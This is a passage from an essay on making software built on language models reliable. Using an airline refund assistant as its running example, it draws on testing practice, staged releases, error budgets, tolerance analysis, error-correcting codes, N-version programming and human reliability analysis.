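De Millo and colleagues also worried that people who are sure a system can't fail will remove the redundancy that would limit the damage if it did, a danger they called the "Titanic effect." The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because verified programs shouldn't have any. An airline with a proved payment gate might similarly stop checking each day's refunds against its bookings.

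Swartout and Balzer, who were building tools for specification, argued against the idea that a team can finish the specification before it starts on the code. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) gives two reasons why the specification changes during implementation. The available technology may force a change, as when programmers store a stack (a list that grows and shrinks at one end) in an array of fixed size and so limit its depth. Programmers may also discover an improvement as they write the code. If they reuse an existing pattern-matching routine for an editor's search command, for example, they may find that users can now search with wild cards, and add that to the specification. The airline could also have to change its specification if it required the assistant to check whether a customer had flown, and then learned that its booking system records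 flights only overnight.

In *Specification and Transformation*, Feather (1984) described the same research group's experience with Gist, a specification language modelled on the expressiveness of English. He wrote that a gap would always remain between what people intend and any formal statement of it. Gist specifications were hard to read, and even experienced users found errors more easily with a tool that paraphrased the specifications in English.

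Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process* (1986), went further and argued that no team had ever derived a system from its requirements without error, and that probably none ever would. Customers don't know exactly what they want, some facts emerge only during the work, and outside events overturn earlier decisions. They advised teams to "fake it" by producing the documents an ideal process would have produced, correcting them whenever they learned something, and recording the alternatives they rejected and why. One requirements document written this way was still in use many years after the software went into service, and testers relied on it to choose their tests.

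Working through the problem twice may matter more than whether the team starts with a specification or a prototype. Berry and Wing (1984), who worked on specification and verification themselves, noted that some teams succeed by writing a specification before they build and others by prototyping first. In both cases the final version is the team's second careful attempt at the problem. If Berry and Wing are right, advocates of specification may be crediting the document with a benefit that comes from the second attempt.

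### Staged release and error budgets

Companies with large online services run and repair them using a routine with several layers. The first is a *regression suite*, a collection of tests that programmers rerun after every change, including cases that exposed earlier bugs. Hoare described large projects that ran theirs overnight or at the weekend and kept the previous version if the new one failed.

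Extensive testing can keep serious bugs rare. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), describes his years at Centaur, a small maker of x86 processors. It had about 20 test engineers, about 20 designers, and some 1,000 machines that ran tests at all hours. About 80% of those machines generated new random tests, and the rest ran a regression suite that took three months to complete. Nobody reviewed code by default. By Luu's account, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. This is one former employee's recollection of a chip company, although he says the approach has since worked on every kind of software he has tried it on.

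No test suite catches everything, so engineers release a change to a few users first. O'Reilly's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from a workbook by Google engineers, calls the part of the service that gets the change the "canary" and the rest the "control". Engineers compare the two before deciding whether to continue the release. If the canary behaves strangely, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* tells engineers to "roll back first and diagnose afterward", because customers suffer until the failure ends, whether or not anyone understands it.

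An *error budget* sets how much failure a team will tolerate over a period. It is 1 minus the reliability target. For a service that should be available 99.9% of the time, the budget over 30 days is

$$(1 - 0.999) \times 30 \times 24 \times 60 = 43.2 \text{ minutes.}$$

Suppose a bad release stops the service completely and the team takes 30 minutes to notice and restore the old version. If every customer got the release at once, it uses up 30 of the 43 minutes of downtime allowed that month. If only 5% of customers got it, it uses the equivalent of 1.5 minutes, and the team could repeat the mistake 28 times in a month without missing its target. A team with downtime left in its budget can release more often, while one that has used it up has a reason to slow down. Google's *Embracing Risk* treats reliability beyond the target as a cost, and aims for a service that is "reliable enough, but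 no more reliable than it needs to be".

These practices work best for obvious failures, such as crashes. The refund assistant can be available every minute of the month and still approve the wrong refunds. The airline could instead base its error budget on decisions, allowing 10 wrong ones in every 10,000. But if the assistant handles 1,000 requests a day and a new prompt goes to 5% of them, the canary covers only 50 requests a day. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about one wrong refund every 20 days, and somebody would still have to recognise it. SRE Weekly's *Issue #496* summarises a related warning from the engineer Lorin Hochstein that a slow rollout can make a problem harder to detect. Rolling back restores the old prompt, but it doesn't recover money already paid or take back a promise like the one Moffatt relied on.

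### The evaluation loop

Teams that build language-model applications have adapted this routine. They begin by collecting real runs. For the refund assistant, a run includes the whole conversation, the bookings the assistant looked up and the payments it made. The sample should be random rather than drawn from complaints, because few customers will report a refund they weren't owed.

People then read the runs and label what went wrong, such as approving a claim made after travel, paying the wrong amount or misstating the deadline. Counting the labels helps the team decide what to fix first. The developers turn a selection of runs into graded cases, each with the customer's message, the state of the booking and a way to mark the result. Ordinary code can mark the amount, but a person or another model has to mark the wording. If a model does it, people have to check a sample of its marks.

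Next the developers change the prompt or the design, for instance by moving the refund calculation into code. They rerun all the cases, including those that passed before, and compare the two versions.

This comparison is easy to get wrong. Suppose the old version passes 170 of 200 cases and the new one passes 180. If these were two separate samples of 200, the gain of 5 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points, so chance could explain it. But both versions faced the same cases, and the developers can count the ones that changed. Say the new version fixed 14 and broke 4. The gain and its margin are then

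$$\frac{14 - 4}{200} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{14 + 4 - (14-4)^2/200}}{200} \approx 5\% \pm 4.1\%.$$

The improvement is probably real. The four regressions are still worth reading before release, since one of them could do more harm than all 14 repairs do good. Because the model's answers vary, a careful team runs each case several times. It then averages the results for each case before comparing versions, because five runs of 200 cases don't amount to 1,000 independent cases.

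Even a sound comparison doesn't show how often the assistant fails in service. Developers fill the test set with past failures, so an assistant that passes 90% of it may do much better with ordinary customers. To estimate the real failure rate, they need a fresh random sample, and the $3/p$ rule gives the required size. They may also fit the prompt to the cases without noticing. In 1996, Hoare advised teams to design more tests than they could ever run and to pick some at random at the last minute, so that programmers under pressure couldn't adapt the program to the tests. Holding back some cases until the end serves the same purpose for a prompt. A single comparison also can't show whether many rounds of repair add up to a reliable system.

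In practice many teams are less careful than this. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners from various industries who were building applications such as banking chatbots and tools that summarise call-centre conversations. They described an endless cycle in which a user hits an unexpected case, a developer adds a rule to the prompt, and a quick check follows. One had spent two months adjusting prompts and said that "at some point we just had to settle". Their test sets were often informal, although some teams sorted cases by difficulty and put serious effort into harmful or off-topic requests. Five interviews are too few to show how common these habits are.

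### Learning what to want

The best argument for testing, observing and repairing is that people find out what they want by looking at outputs. Lee and Kahng credit Shankar and colleagues (2024) with the term *criteria drift* for how users' standards change as they work with a model's outputs. Criteria drift extends Swartout and Balzer's earlier point about code to users' judgement.

A manager at the airline might ask for sympathetic replies, read fifty of them, and decide that three sentences of condolence before a refusal sound insincere. She might also notice the assistant telling customers that they would have qualified if they had applied before the flight. This is true and perhaps useful, but it could be cruel to hear. Nobody would have thought to write a requirement about it in advance.

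Criteria drift also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If the manager grades the old prompt's replies in March and the new prompt's replies in April, by a stricter standard, the difference in scores reflects both the change in the assistant and the change in her standard. To compare the two prompts, she has to grade both sets again by the April standard.

Lee and Kahng's own system builds on this. A user marks a bad output and explains what is wrong with it, the system generates similar cases for the user to label, and the user revises the prompt and compares the results on a growing test set. In a study with 16 participants, people who used the system wrote more detailed instructions, with explicit boundaries, and built larger test sets than people using a baseline tool. The laboratory study was small and didn't measure failures in service. Its participants also used examples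 to arrive at something close to a written policy.

Drift is a good reason to look at outputs before settling the requirements for tone or helpfulness, but a much weaker reason to leave the refund amount unspecified, because the airline's fare rules set it regardless of what anyone thinks of the replies.

### Twice the changes and no larger share of reverts

Recent evidence suggests that a company can speed up greatly without an obvious loss of quality, though it concerns models that write code rather than models that run in the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for output to be doubled with AI. Proposed code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to each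 developer's own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused. The share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly.

Meanwhile, people were checking less of the code. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues read the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that it doesn't measure defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Even if the revert rate stays constant, doubling the number of changes can double the faults that reach customers. At this company, reverts per developer rose, though more slowly than changes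 overall.

Thin code review extends beyond one firm. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged changes made by people working with AI had received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked tens of thousands of merged changes a quarter and found fewer human comments per thousand lines on every type of change, including those without detectable AI use. Luu is comfortable shipping unreviewed code, but only with strong tests and outside feedback, such as staged releases and support tickets. He finds that models write poor tests without guidance.

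### Is a test suite a specification?

Advocates of specification reply that people who write tests are writing a specification one case at a time. Each graded case specifies the permitted outputs $P(x)$ for one input $x$, so 200 cases cover 200 inputs and leave the rest unspecified.

The reply is largely right. Hoare wanted teams to generate tests directly from the specification. Centaur's random tests needed a standard for the correct result, and Centaur had one because its x86 processors must run programs written for other companies' x86 chips. An error budget is meaningless until somebody defines failure. Rayside, Milicevic and colleagues argue in *Agile Specifications* that formal methods and agile methods, which favour short cycles of building and testing, are separated more by the limits of current technology than by any deep disagreement.

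Still, a list of cases doesn't state which facts decide the outcome, as a rule does. Suppose a case records that the assistant should refuse a claim made between two one-way flights, as Moffatt's was. The case doesn't show whether the airline refuses because the first flight is over or because the customer sent no proof of the death. A prompt based on either reason would pass, but the two prompts would treat the next customer differently. Two graders might also label similar claims in opposite ways, and nobody would notice until someone tried to state the rule. The rule also needs the cases, because "completed travel" seemed clear until a customer applied halfway through a trip.

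De Millo and colleagues raised a difficulty that applies to both approaches. Checking a program against a specification is informative only if the two are independent, and in real projects people revise each in light of the other. Graded cases have the same weakness. When a new prompt keeps failing a case, a developer can improve the prompt or decide the answer was acceptable and change the label, and the score rises either way. Changing the label is sometimes right, because the original was a mistake. A team that follows Parnas and Clements by recording why it changed each label can at least tell later whether a higher score came from a better prompt or a new label.

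## The case from other engineering: designing with random parts

Proof and repair both aim to remove wrong behaviour from a program. Engineers in other fields often accept that a part will vary or fail, and design the rest of the system to work anyway. In August 2025, several programmers argued that software built on language models needs the same approach, and that programmers had been unusual in expecting their parts to behave identically every time.

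Most classical engineers deal with probabilistic components all the time, according to potatolicious, a Hacker News commenter who trained as a mechanical engineer. The comment answered a reader who thought the job title "AI Engineer" was a joke, because classical engineers answer for the correctness of their work. Potatolicious replied that an inability to deal with such components "is disqualifying from many engineering endeavors". A supplier sells a metal sheet as 1 mm thick, plus or minus 0.05 mm, and designers allow for the difference. Process engineers likewise allow for the rate at which people on a production line make mistakes. Software, potatolicious wrote, had enjoyed "the luxury of purely deterministic expectations" for most of its history. Willison (2025), a developer with a widely read blog, reposted the comment on August 21.

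A week later, Martin Fowler's *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* (2025) made the same comparison. Structural engineers build in tolerance for factors they can't measure, and Fowler suggested that language models may mark the point where programmers start doing the same. In an interview for The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AI will change software engineering*, he asked what the tolerances of this nondeterminism are. He expected some teams to "skate too close to the edge" and have software failures comparable to bridge collapses, especially in security.

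Omar Khattab, an AI researcher, thought programmers already had some of the necessary experience. Breunig's *Building Castles in the Air, but With Surprise Physics* quotes his remark that any program that makes network requests has these properties. Khattab added that programmers reason the same way whenever they rely on a complex function's contract without following its code. Haldar's *But LLMs are not deterministic!* gives further examples from ordinary computing, such as threads that run in an unpredictable order, which programmers synchronise so that the result is the same.

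The commenter Fellshard objected that engineers cope with randomness in their surroundings, whereas a developer who adds a language model brings new randomness into the system. Potatolicious pointed out that factories do this too. A manager can buy a robot to fit the stator, the fixed part of a motor, into its housing, or hire a person who will sometimes get it wrong. Many managers hire the person because the robot costs more than the mistakes. This is a good answer only if the manager knows roughly how often each fails.

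### Adding up small errors

Suppose a designer stacks ten of the 1 mm sheets. If all ten are as thick as the tolerance allows, the stack is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 mm too high. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the sheets vary independently, because some will be thick and others thin. The designer can then add the squares of the tolerances and take the root:

$$T = \sqrt{10 \times 0.05^2} \approx 0.16 \text{ mm}.$$

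*Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods* (Scholz, 1995), a review written at Boeing, sets out the assumptions behind this formula. The sheets vary independently, their thicknesses follow a normal curve centred on exactly 1 mm, and the tolerance is three standard deviations, so 99.73% of sheets fall within it. Under these assumptions, 99.73% of stacks come within 0.16 mm of the intended height, and the designer accepts that 27 in 10,000 won't.

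In return, the parts can be much cheaper. Under the worst-case method, the designer would have to order sheets accurate to 0.016 mm to keep every stack within 0.16 mm. The advantage also grows with the number of parts, because the worst case increases in proportion to that number and the statistical figure only in proportion to its square root.

A small error shared by all the parts invalidates the statistical allowance. If the rolling mill makes sheets 0.02 mm too thick on average, every sheet may still pass inspection, but the ten offsets add up to 0.2 mm, which is already more than the allowance. *Error Accumulation*, a set of lecture notes from Walla Walla University, describes how this can easily happen. A machine operator removes metal only until the part enters the permitted range, so the parts cluster at the thick end.

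Scholz reports that more assemblies failed in practice than the basic formula predicted. One remedy is to add the possible offsets in full and combine only the remaining variation by squares. If each sheet's average may be off by 0.02 mm, and individual sheets vary by 0.03 mm around that average, the allowance becomes

$$10 \times 0.02 + \sqrt{10 \times 0.03^2} \approx 0.29 \text{ mm}.$$

### Leaving a margin

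Fowler's wife is a structural engineer, and he describes her as always asking how much to add beyond what the mathematics requires. One way to answer is the *reliability index*, which compares the gap between average strength and average load with the combined spread of the two:

$$\beta = \frac{\mu_{\text{strength}} - \mu_{\text{load}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{strength}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{load}}^2}}.$$

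For a beam with an average strength of 150 units and a standard deviation of 15, carrying an average load of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the index is $50/\sqrt{225+400} = 50/25 = 2$. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the load exceeds the strength about 2.3% of the time. Raising the average strength by a third, to 200, without changing its spread doubles the index to 4 and makes failure about 700 times less likely, at about 3 in 100,000.

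Making the material more uniform would help much less. Even if every beam had a strength of exactly 150, the varying load would keep the index at 50/20 = 2.5 and the chance of failure at 0.6%. For anyone building with a language model, the most attractive part of the argument is that a system can become far more reliable while its parts remain as variable as before.

However, the figure of 3 in 100,000 depends on extreme loads and weak beams that hardly anyone has measured. Suppose 1 load in 1,000 comes from something the engineer left out, such as a convoy of heavy lorries, and reaches 250 units. Nearly every beam of strength 200 would fail under it, so the real chance of failure would be about 1 in 1,000, roughly thirty times the calculated figure.

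### Telling a change from ordinary variation

Both calculations fail if the parts gradually change. Manufacturers look for such changes with a *control chart*, which plots measurements over time against two limits. For the sheets, an inspector might measure four every hour and plot their average. Single sheets have a standard deviation of about 0.017 mm and averages of four have half that, so limits three standard deviations of the average from the 1 mm mean are 0.975 and 1.025 mm.

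While the mill runs as usual, about 1 average in 370 falls outside the limits by chance. If the true average drifts up to 1.025 mm, half of the averages fall outside, and the inspector waits about two hours for a warning. About 93% of the sheets are still within tolerance after that drift, so the factory can correct the mill before it produces much scrap.

The operator can also use the limits to decide when to leave the mill alone. An operator who resets it after every sheet to cancel the last sheet's deviation is reacting to random variation and doubles the variance. A developer who rewrites a prompt after each isolated bad reply may be making the same mistake.

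The airline could chart the share of refund requests that its assistant approves. With 1,000 requests a day and a normal approval rate of 20%, the control limits are about 16.2% and 23.8%. If a replacement model approved 25%, the airline would probably know by the end of the model's first day. But a snowstorm that cancelled hundreds of flights could also push the rate above the upper limit. The chart would also miss errors that cancel out, such as ten requests wrongly approved and ten others wrongly refused.

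### Repairing messages and sending them again

Communications engineers have to send exact messages over lines that corrupt them at random. Suppose noise flips 1 bit in 100. The sender can transmit every bit three times and have the receiver take the majority, which is wrong only if at least two of the three copies flip:

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

This cuts errors from 1 in 100 to 3 in 10,000, but makes the message three times as long. The Hamming code, an *error-correcting code*, needs fewer extra bits. It adds three check bits to every four data bits, and each check bit records whether a different trio of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If a single bit flips, the combination of checks that fail identifies it, so the receiver can flip it back. The code reduces the share of four-bit blocks that arrive damaged from 3.9% to 0.2%, and makes the message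 only 75% longer.

The code fails when two bits in one block flip, and real interference often comes in bursts that damage several neighbouring bits. Engineers therefore shuffle the bits before sending them, so that adjacent bits belong to different blocks. A burst then damages many blocks slightly, and the code can repair each one. By rearranging the message, the designers made the errors nearly independent instead of hoping they would be.

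When repairing a damaged message is impractical, the receiver only has to detect the damage. The sender attaches a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the numbers differ, the receiver discards the message, and the sender transmits it again after getting no acknowledgement. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, five attempts will all fail 1 time in 100,000. Retrying doesn't help when every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a cut cable.

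Haldar bases his case partly on *End-to-end Arguments in System Design*, a classic paper on where such checks belong. A file can cross the network intact and then be damaged when the computer writes it to disk, so only a check on the final copy covers the whole transfer. For the airline, a checksum can confirm that the payment service received exactly the instruction the assistant sent, but it can't confirm that the customer was owed the money, which is what the final check would need to establish.

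### A reliable machine made entirely of unreliable parts

Codes depend on the computers at each end working properly. John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics*, dropped that assumption and asked whether a computer could be dependable if every component in it sometimes failed. He supposed that each component gives the wrong output with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others.

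His first design runs three copies of a machine on the same input and takes the majority answer. The component that counts the votes can fail as well. If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, the result of the vote is wrong with probability

$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

If components fail 0.5% of the time and each copy of the machine is wrong 10% of the time, one majority vote among three copies reduces the error to about 3.3%. Tripling that whole arrangement and voting again gives 0.8%, and a third round gives 0.5%. Further rounds achieve almost nothing because the final voting component still fails 0.5% of the time. If the component failure rate $\varepsilon$ is 1/6 or more, every vote makes the answer less reliable, and repeated voting moves the error rate toward 50%.

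To get below the failure rate of a single component, von Neumann carried each signal on a large bundle of wires. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the signal means yes, and if at most 7% are on, it means no. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. With the same components, which fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations and a bundle of 10,000 in about 3 out of 10 billion. He could therefore make the machine as reliable as he liked by using larger bundles, as long as its components failed less than about 1.07% of the time. But a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed about 14,000 wires in every bundle to run for eight hours between errors, and he called the method impractical for the technology of his day.

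He also questioned its assumptions, saying that malfunctions would more realistically depend on each other and on the state of the machine, and doubting that a component's failure rate would stay constant. In a circuit with loops, a mistake can return to the component that made it and repeat indefinitely, so he randomly rearranged the wires between stages, much as communications engineers shuffle bits. A later Bell Labs paper, *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968), showed that a computer made only of unreliable components can work reliably on information held in stable memories. The first of its two models again assumed that malfunctions are independent from one use of a component to the next.

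### Programs that are random on purpose

Programmers sometimes add randomness deliberately because it makes a program faster. Encryption software needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long, and finding the factors of such a number, if it has any, can take impossibly long. The Miller–Rabin test instead picks a random smaller number and does a quick calculation with it. A prime always passes. If the number is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible picks expose it, so a single run misses it with probability of at most 1/4. Twenty runs all miss it with probability of at most

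$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{20} \approx 10^{-12}.$$

This is the approach's clearest success because mathematicians have proved the bound. It holds for every number, even one an attacker chose to cause trouble. The runs are independent because the program makes a fresh random pick each time. No comparable theorem covers a language model that answers the same question twenty times.

### Requirements that allow some failures

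An engineer can write a limit such as 1 misleading reply in 1,000 as precisely as any other requirement. If $Y(x)$ is the output of one run on input $x$, and $P(x)$ is the set of permitted outputs, as before, then a failure rate of at most $\delta$ means

$$\Pr\big[\,Y(x) \in P(x)\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A required success rate can apply to every input or only on average over the operating conditions, and the difference matters a great deal. The Miller–Rabin test meets its required rate for every input. Suppose that 1 customer in 1,000 applies for a refund between two one-way flights, as Moffatt did, and that the assistant gets all of those cases wrong and every other case right. The assistant then meets an average requirement of 99.9% but fails every customer in Moffatt's position.

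In the Hacker News thread, whatevertrevor mentioned a bridge that will withstand a 10-year flood but not a 100-year flood. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year, so the chance of a flood that size over 50 years is about 39%. Anyone can decide whether that risk is acceptable, and an engineer can calculate the load and check the design against it. The commenter complained that people who build software with AI often don't state what behaviour they guarantee.

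In reply, potatolicious agreed but blamed software's longstanding culture rather than AI. Before language models became popular, most machine-learning teams knew their systems' *precision* and *recall*. For the refund assistant, precision is the share of approved refunds that customers were owed, and recall is the share of owed refunds that it approved. If 200 customers are owed a refund, and the assistant approves refunds for 190 of them and for 10 customers who are not owed one, both figures are 95%. An airline worried about cost might require higher precision, while a regulator would probably care more about recall.

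### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Redundancy works so well in hardware that engineers tried it on software. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and they fail independently, two or more fail on about 3 inputs in a million.

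*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor, and produced 241 true-or-false results for each input. The students could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

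Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ. More than one student also tested whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 degrees, forgetting that it can also be 180. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was at fault. The students had named surprisingly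 similar parts of the problem as the hardest, and people working separately on a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have eliminated most of these faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the critics had not tested their own programs for independence. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA team led by David Eckhardt tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent.

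Voting still helped considerably. According to the reply, the 1986 programs failed on an average of 700 inputs in a million when used alone and about 40 in a million when used in threes. If their failures had been independent, the groups of three would have failed on only about 1 in a million. Voting therefore reduced failures about seventeenfold, though an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a far larger improvement.

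Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents made 69 attempts, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same mistake, whatever the language. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio 419 times. Voting thus protected well against one unusually bad program, but much less against a mistake that many programs shared.

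### Planning for a shared cause

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several parts fail together for one shared reason. A simple model shows how badly this limits redundancy. Suppose that two identical pumps each fail with probability $p$, and that a fraction $\beta$ of the failures come from a cause that stops both. The chance of losing both is approximately

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

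If $p$ is 1 in 1,000 and $\beta$ is 10%, this is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the 1 in a million that independence would give. A third pump of the same kind hardly changes the result, because the shared cause stops it too. The problem is worse for software, because a design fault is present in every copy of a program from its release, while physical parts wear out at different times.

Engineers usually respond by looking for whatever the redundant parts have in common, such as a power supply, a location or a maintenance crew, and separating them. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They point out that hardware designers analyse how parts might fail together and change the design accordingly, rather than relying on chance to make the parts different.

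Designers can also treat disagreement between programs as a warning instead of choosing one output. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. When two programs that controlled railway signals around Gothenburg disagreed, the signals turned red. An airline could have an employee handle a refund whenever two independent calculations gave different amounts. None of these arrangements helps when both programs make the same mistake.

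For the most dangerous systems, even careful separation does not establish that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability such systems need, because testing would take impractically long for a pair of programs, just as it would for one.

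### What an engineer has to know

The statistical tolerance and the reliability index require a known distribution of how the parts behave. Scholz notes that designers often have no measurements when they begin and assume a normal curve. Breunig considers the lack of a known distribution the main difference between language models and the older examples, and writes that developers have to rediscover a model's "probabilistic fingerprint" for every new application. An engineer who doesn't know the distribution can design for the worst case, which requires only limits, but then somebody has to check every part against them, as a gate in front of the payment service does for refunds.

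The process also has to be stable, so that last month's measurements describe this month's parts. A new model or prompt breaks this condition, and a change in the customers can too. If a strike brings in thousands of people with a kind of claim the assistant has rarely handled, the airline needs new measurements even though its software hasn't changed.

Redundancy requires that failures be independent or that the engineer has measured their dependence. Von Neumann's calculation and the ten-sheet stack both assume independence, while the shuffled code and the Miller–Rabin test produce it by design. When engineers can't make failures independent, they can estimate the dependence and accept a smaller benefit from redundancy, as with the 1986 programs.

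Finally, somebody or something has to be able to recognise an error. Suppose that a component is wrong with probability $p$, that a check catches a fraction $c$ of the wrong outputs and never rejects a right one, and that the system tries again after each rejection. If the attempts are independent, the output it finally accepts is wrong with probability

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}.$$

With $p$ at 1% and a check that catches 99% of errors, about 1 accepted output in 10,000 is wrong. If the check catches only half of the errors, about 1 in 200 is wrong, no matter how many retries the system allows. A gate on the refund amount can come close to catching 99% of errors, but the airline would still have to find out how many of the errors in the assistant's sentences its check catches.

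## The case from other engineering: designing with fallible people

Engineers also have to build dependable systems that rely on fallible people. A nuclear power station needs operators to open valves, read gauges and check each other's work, and any of them can skip a step. Its designers use *human reliability analysis* to estimate how often such mistakes will happen and to arrange the work so that the mistakes rarely cause harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned the classic guide to the method, Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980).

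### From a task to an error rate

The analyst divides a task into steps and lists what could go wrong at each one, such as skipping it or turning the wrong switch. The analyst gives each error a basic probability, often 0.003, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, training and badly labelled controls. Suppose an airline employee decides refunds in four steps: reading the claim, looking up the booking, applying the fare rule and entering the amount. If the chance of an error is 0.003 at each step and the steps are independent, $1 - 0.997^4 \approx 1.2\%$ of decisions contain an error.

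Often the steps are not independent. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a technician who calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment and sets that equipment up wrongly 1 time in 100. The first instrument then seems to need adjusting, so the technician adjusts it. When the second seems to need adjusting too, the technician becomes suspicious 9 times in 10 and rechecks the equipment. They assume that anyone who isn't suspicious by then won't become so at the third. The chance of miscalibrating all three is therefore

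$$0.01 \times 1 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.001.$$

An analyst who assumed three independent errors, each with a probability of 1 in 100, would have arrived at 1 in a million.

Many of the handbook's numbers are judgements based on factory and military studies and on the authors' experience in weapons production. The authors considered them accurate enough to compare different ways of arranging the work. That accuracy would be enough for the airline to decide whether a second employee should check each refund.

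### A checker who repeats the mistake

Suppose one employee gets 1% of refunds wrong, and a second, who checks them, would miss 1% of errors when working alone. If the two fail independently, 1 refund in 10,000 is still wrong after the check. Swain and Guttmann call such independence "most unusual". A checker who trusts a colleague expects the work to be right and can overlook even an obvious error.

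They therefore give formulas for five levels of dependence, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine into one:

$$\Pr(\text{checker misses} \mid \text{worker errs}) = a + (1-a)k.$$

Here $k$ is the checker's miss rate when working independently, and $a$ is the degree of dependence. With $k = 0.01$ the results are:

| Dependence | $a$ | Errors the checker misses | Wrong refunds left per 100,000 |
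|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 10 |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 60 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 151 |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 505 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

Under high dependence, a more careful checker hardly helps. Cutting $k$ from 1% to 0.1% lowers the miss rate only from 50.5% to 50.05%, so the airline would gain far more by making the checker more independent of the worker. According to the handbook, dependence increases when two actions are close in time or place, and when the people have similar training and status.

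Whether a second check catches a mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. Someone who checks a tax return by adding a column of figures from the top again will probably repeat any slip. Adding from the bottom makes this less likely, and by the next day the person will have forgotten the sums, so the second attempt is practically independent of the first. But someone who misread an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably misread it again, however long they wait. The same would apply to two airline employees working from a fare rule that doesn't define completed travel.

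The values of $a$ rest on little evidence. Swain and Guttmann chose them because they gave believable answers, and asked for better data. Yang and Park report that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated $a$ for eight pairs of actions by student operators on a reactor simulator and got values from 20% to 100%. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials, with only one or two cases in which both actions failed, so it shows little more than that dependence can be large. The NRC has since developed a model of how the first failure changes the situation in which people take the next action.

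For routine checking in a power station, the handbook assumes that a person misses 10% of errors with a written checklist and 20% without one, but only about 1% if the check requires taking a measurement. It assumes that a second checker misses half of what the first one missed, and it gives no credit for further checkers. In one factory experiment, inspectors found 45% of the defects on the first inspection, about 15% more on each of the next two, and practically none after the sixth.

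These figures apply only if the check really happens. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct setting for a torque wrench and then watch the meter while an assembler tightened a part. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the setting should be. The assembler turned the wrench while looking back at the inspector, and stopped when the inspector said "OK, that's it". An analyst who credited this check with catching 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

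### Designs that do not rely on care

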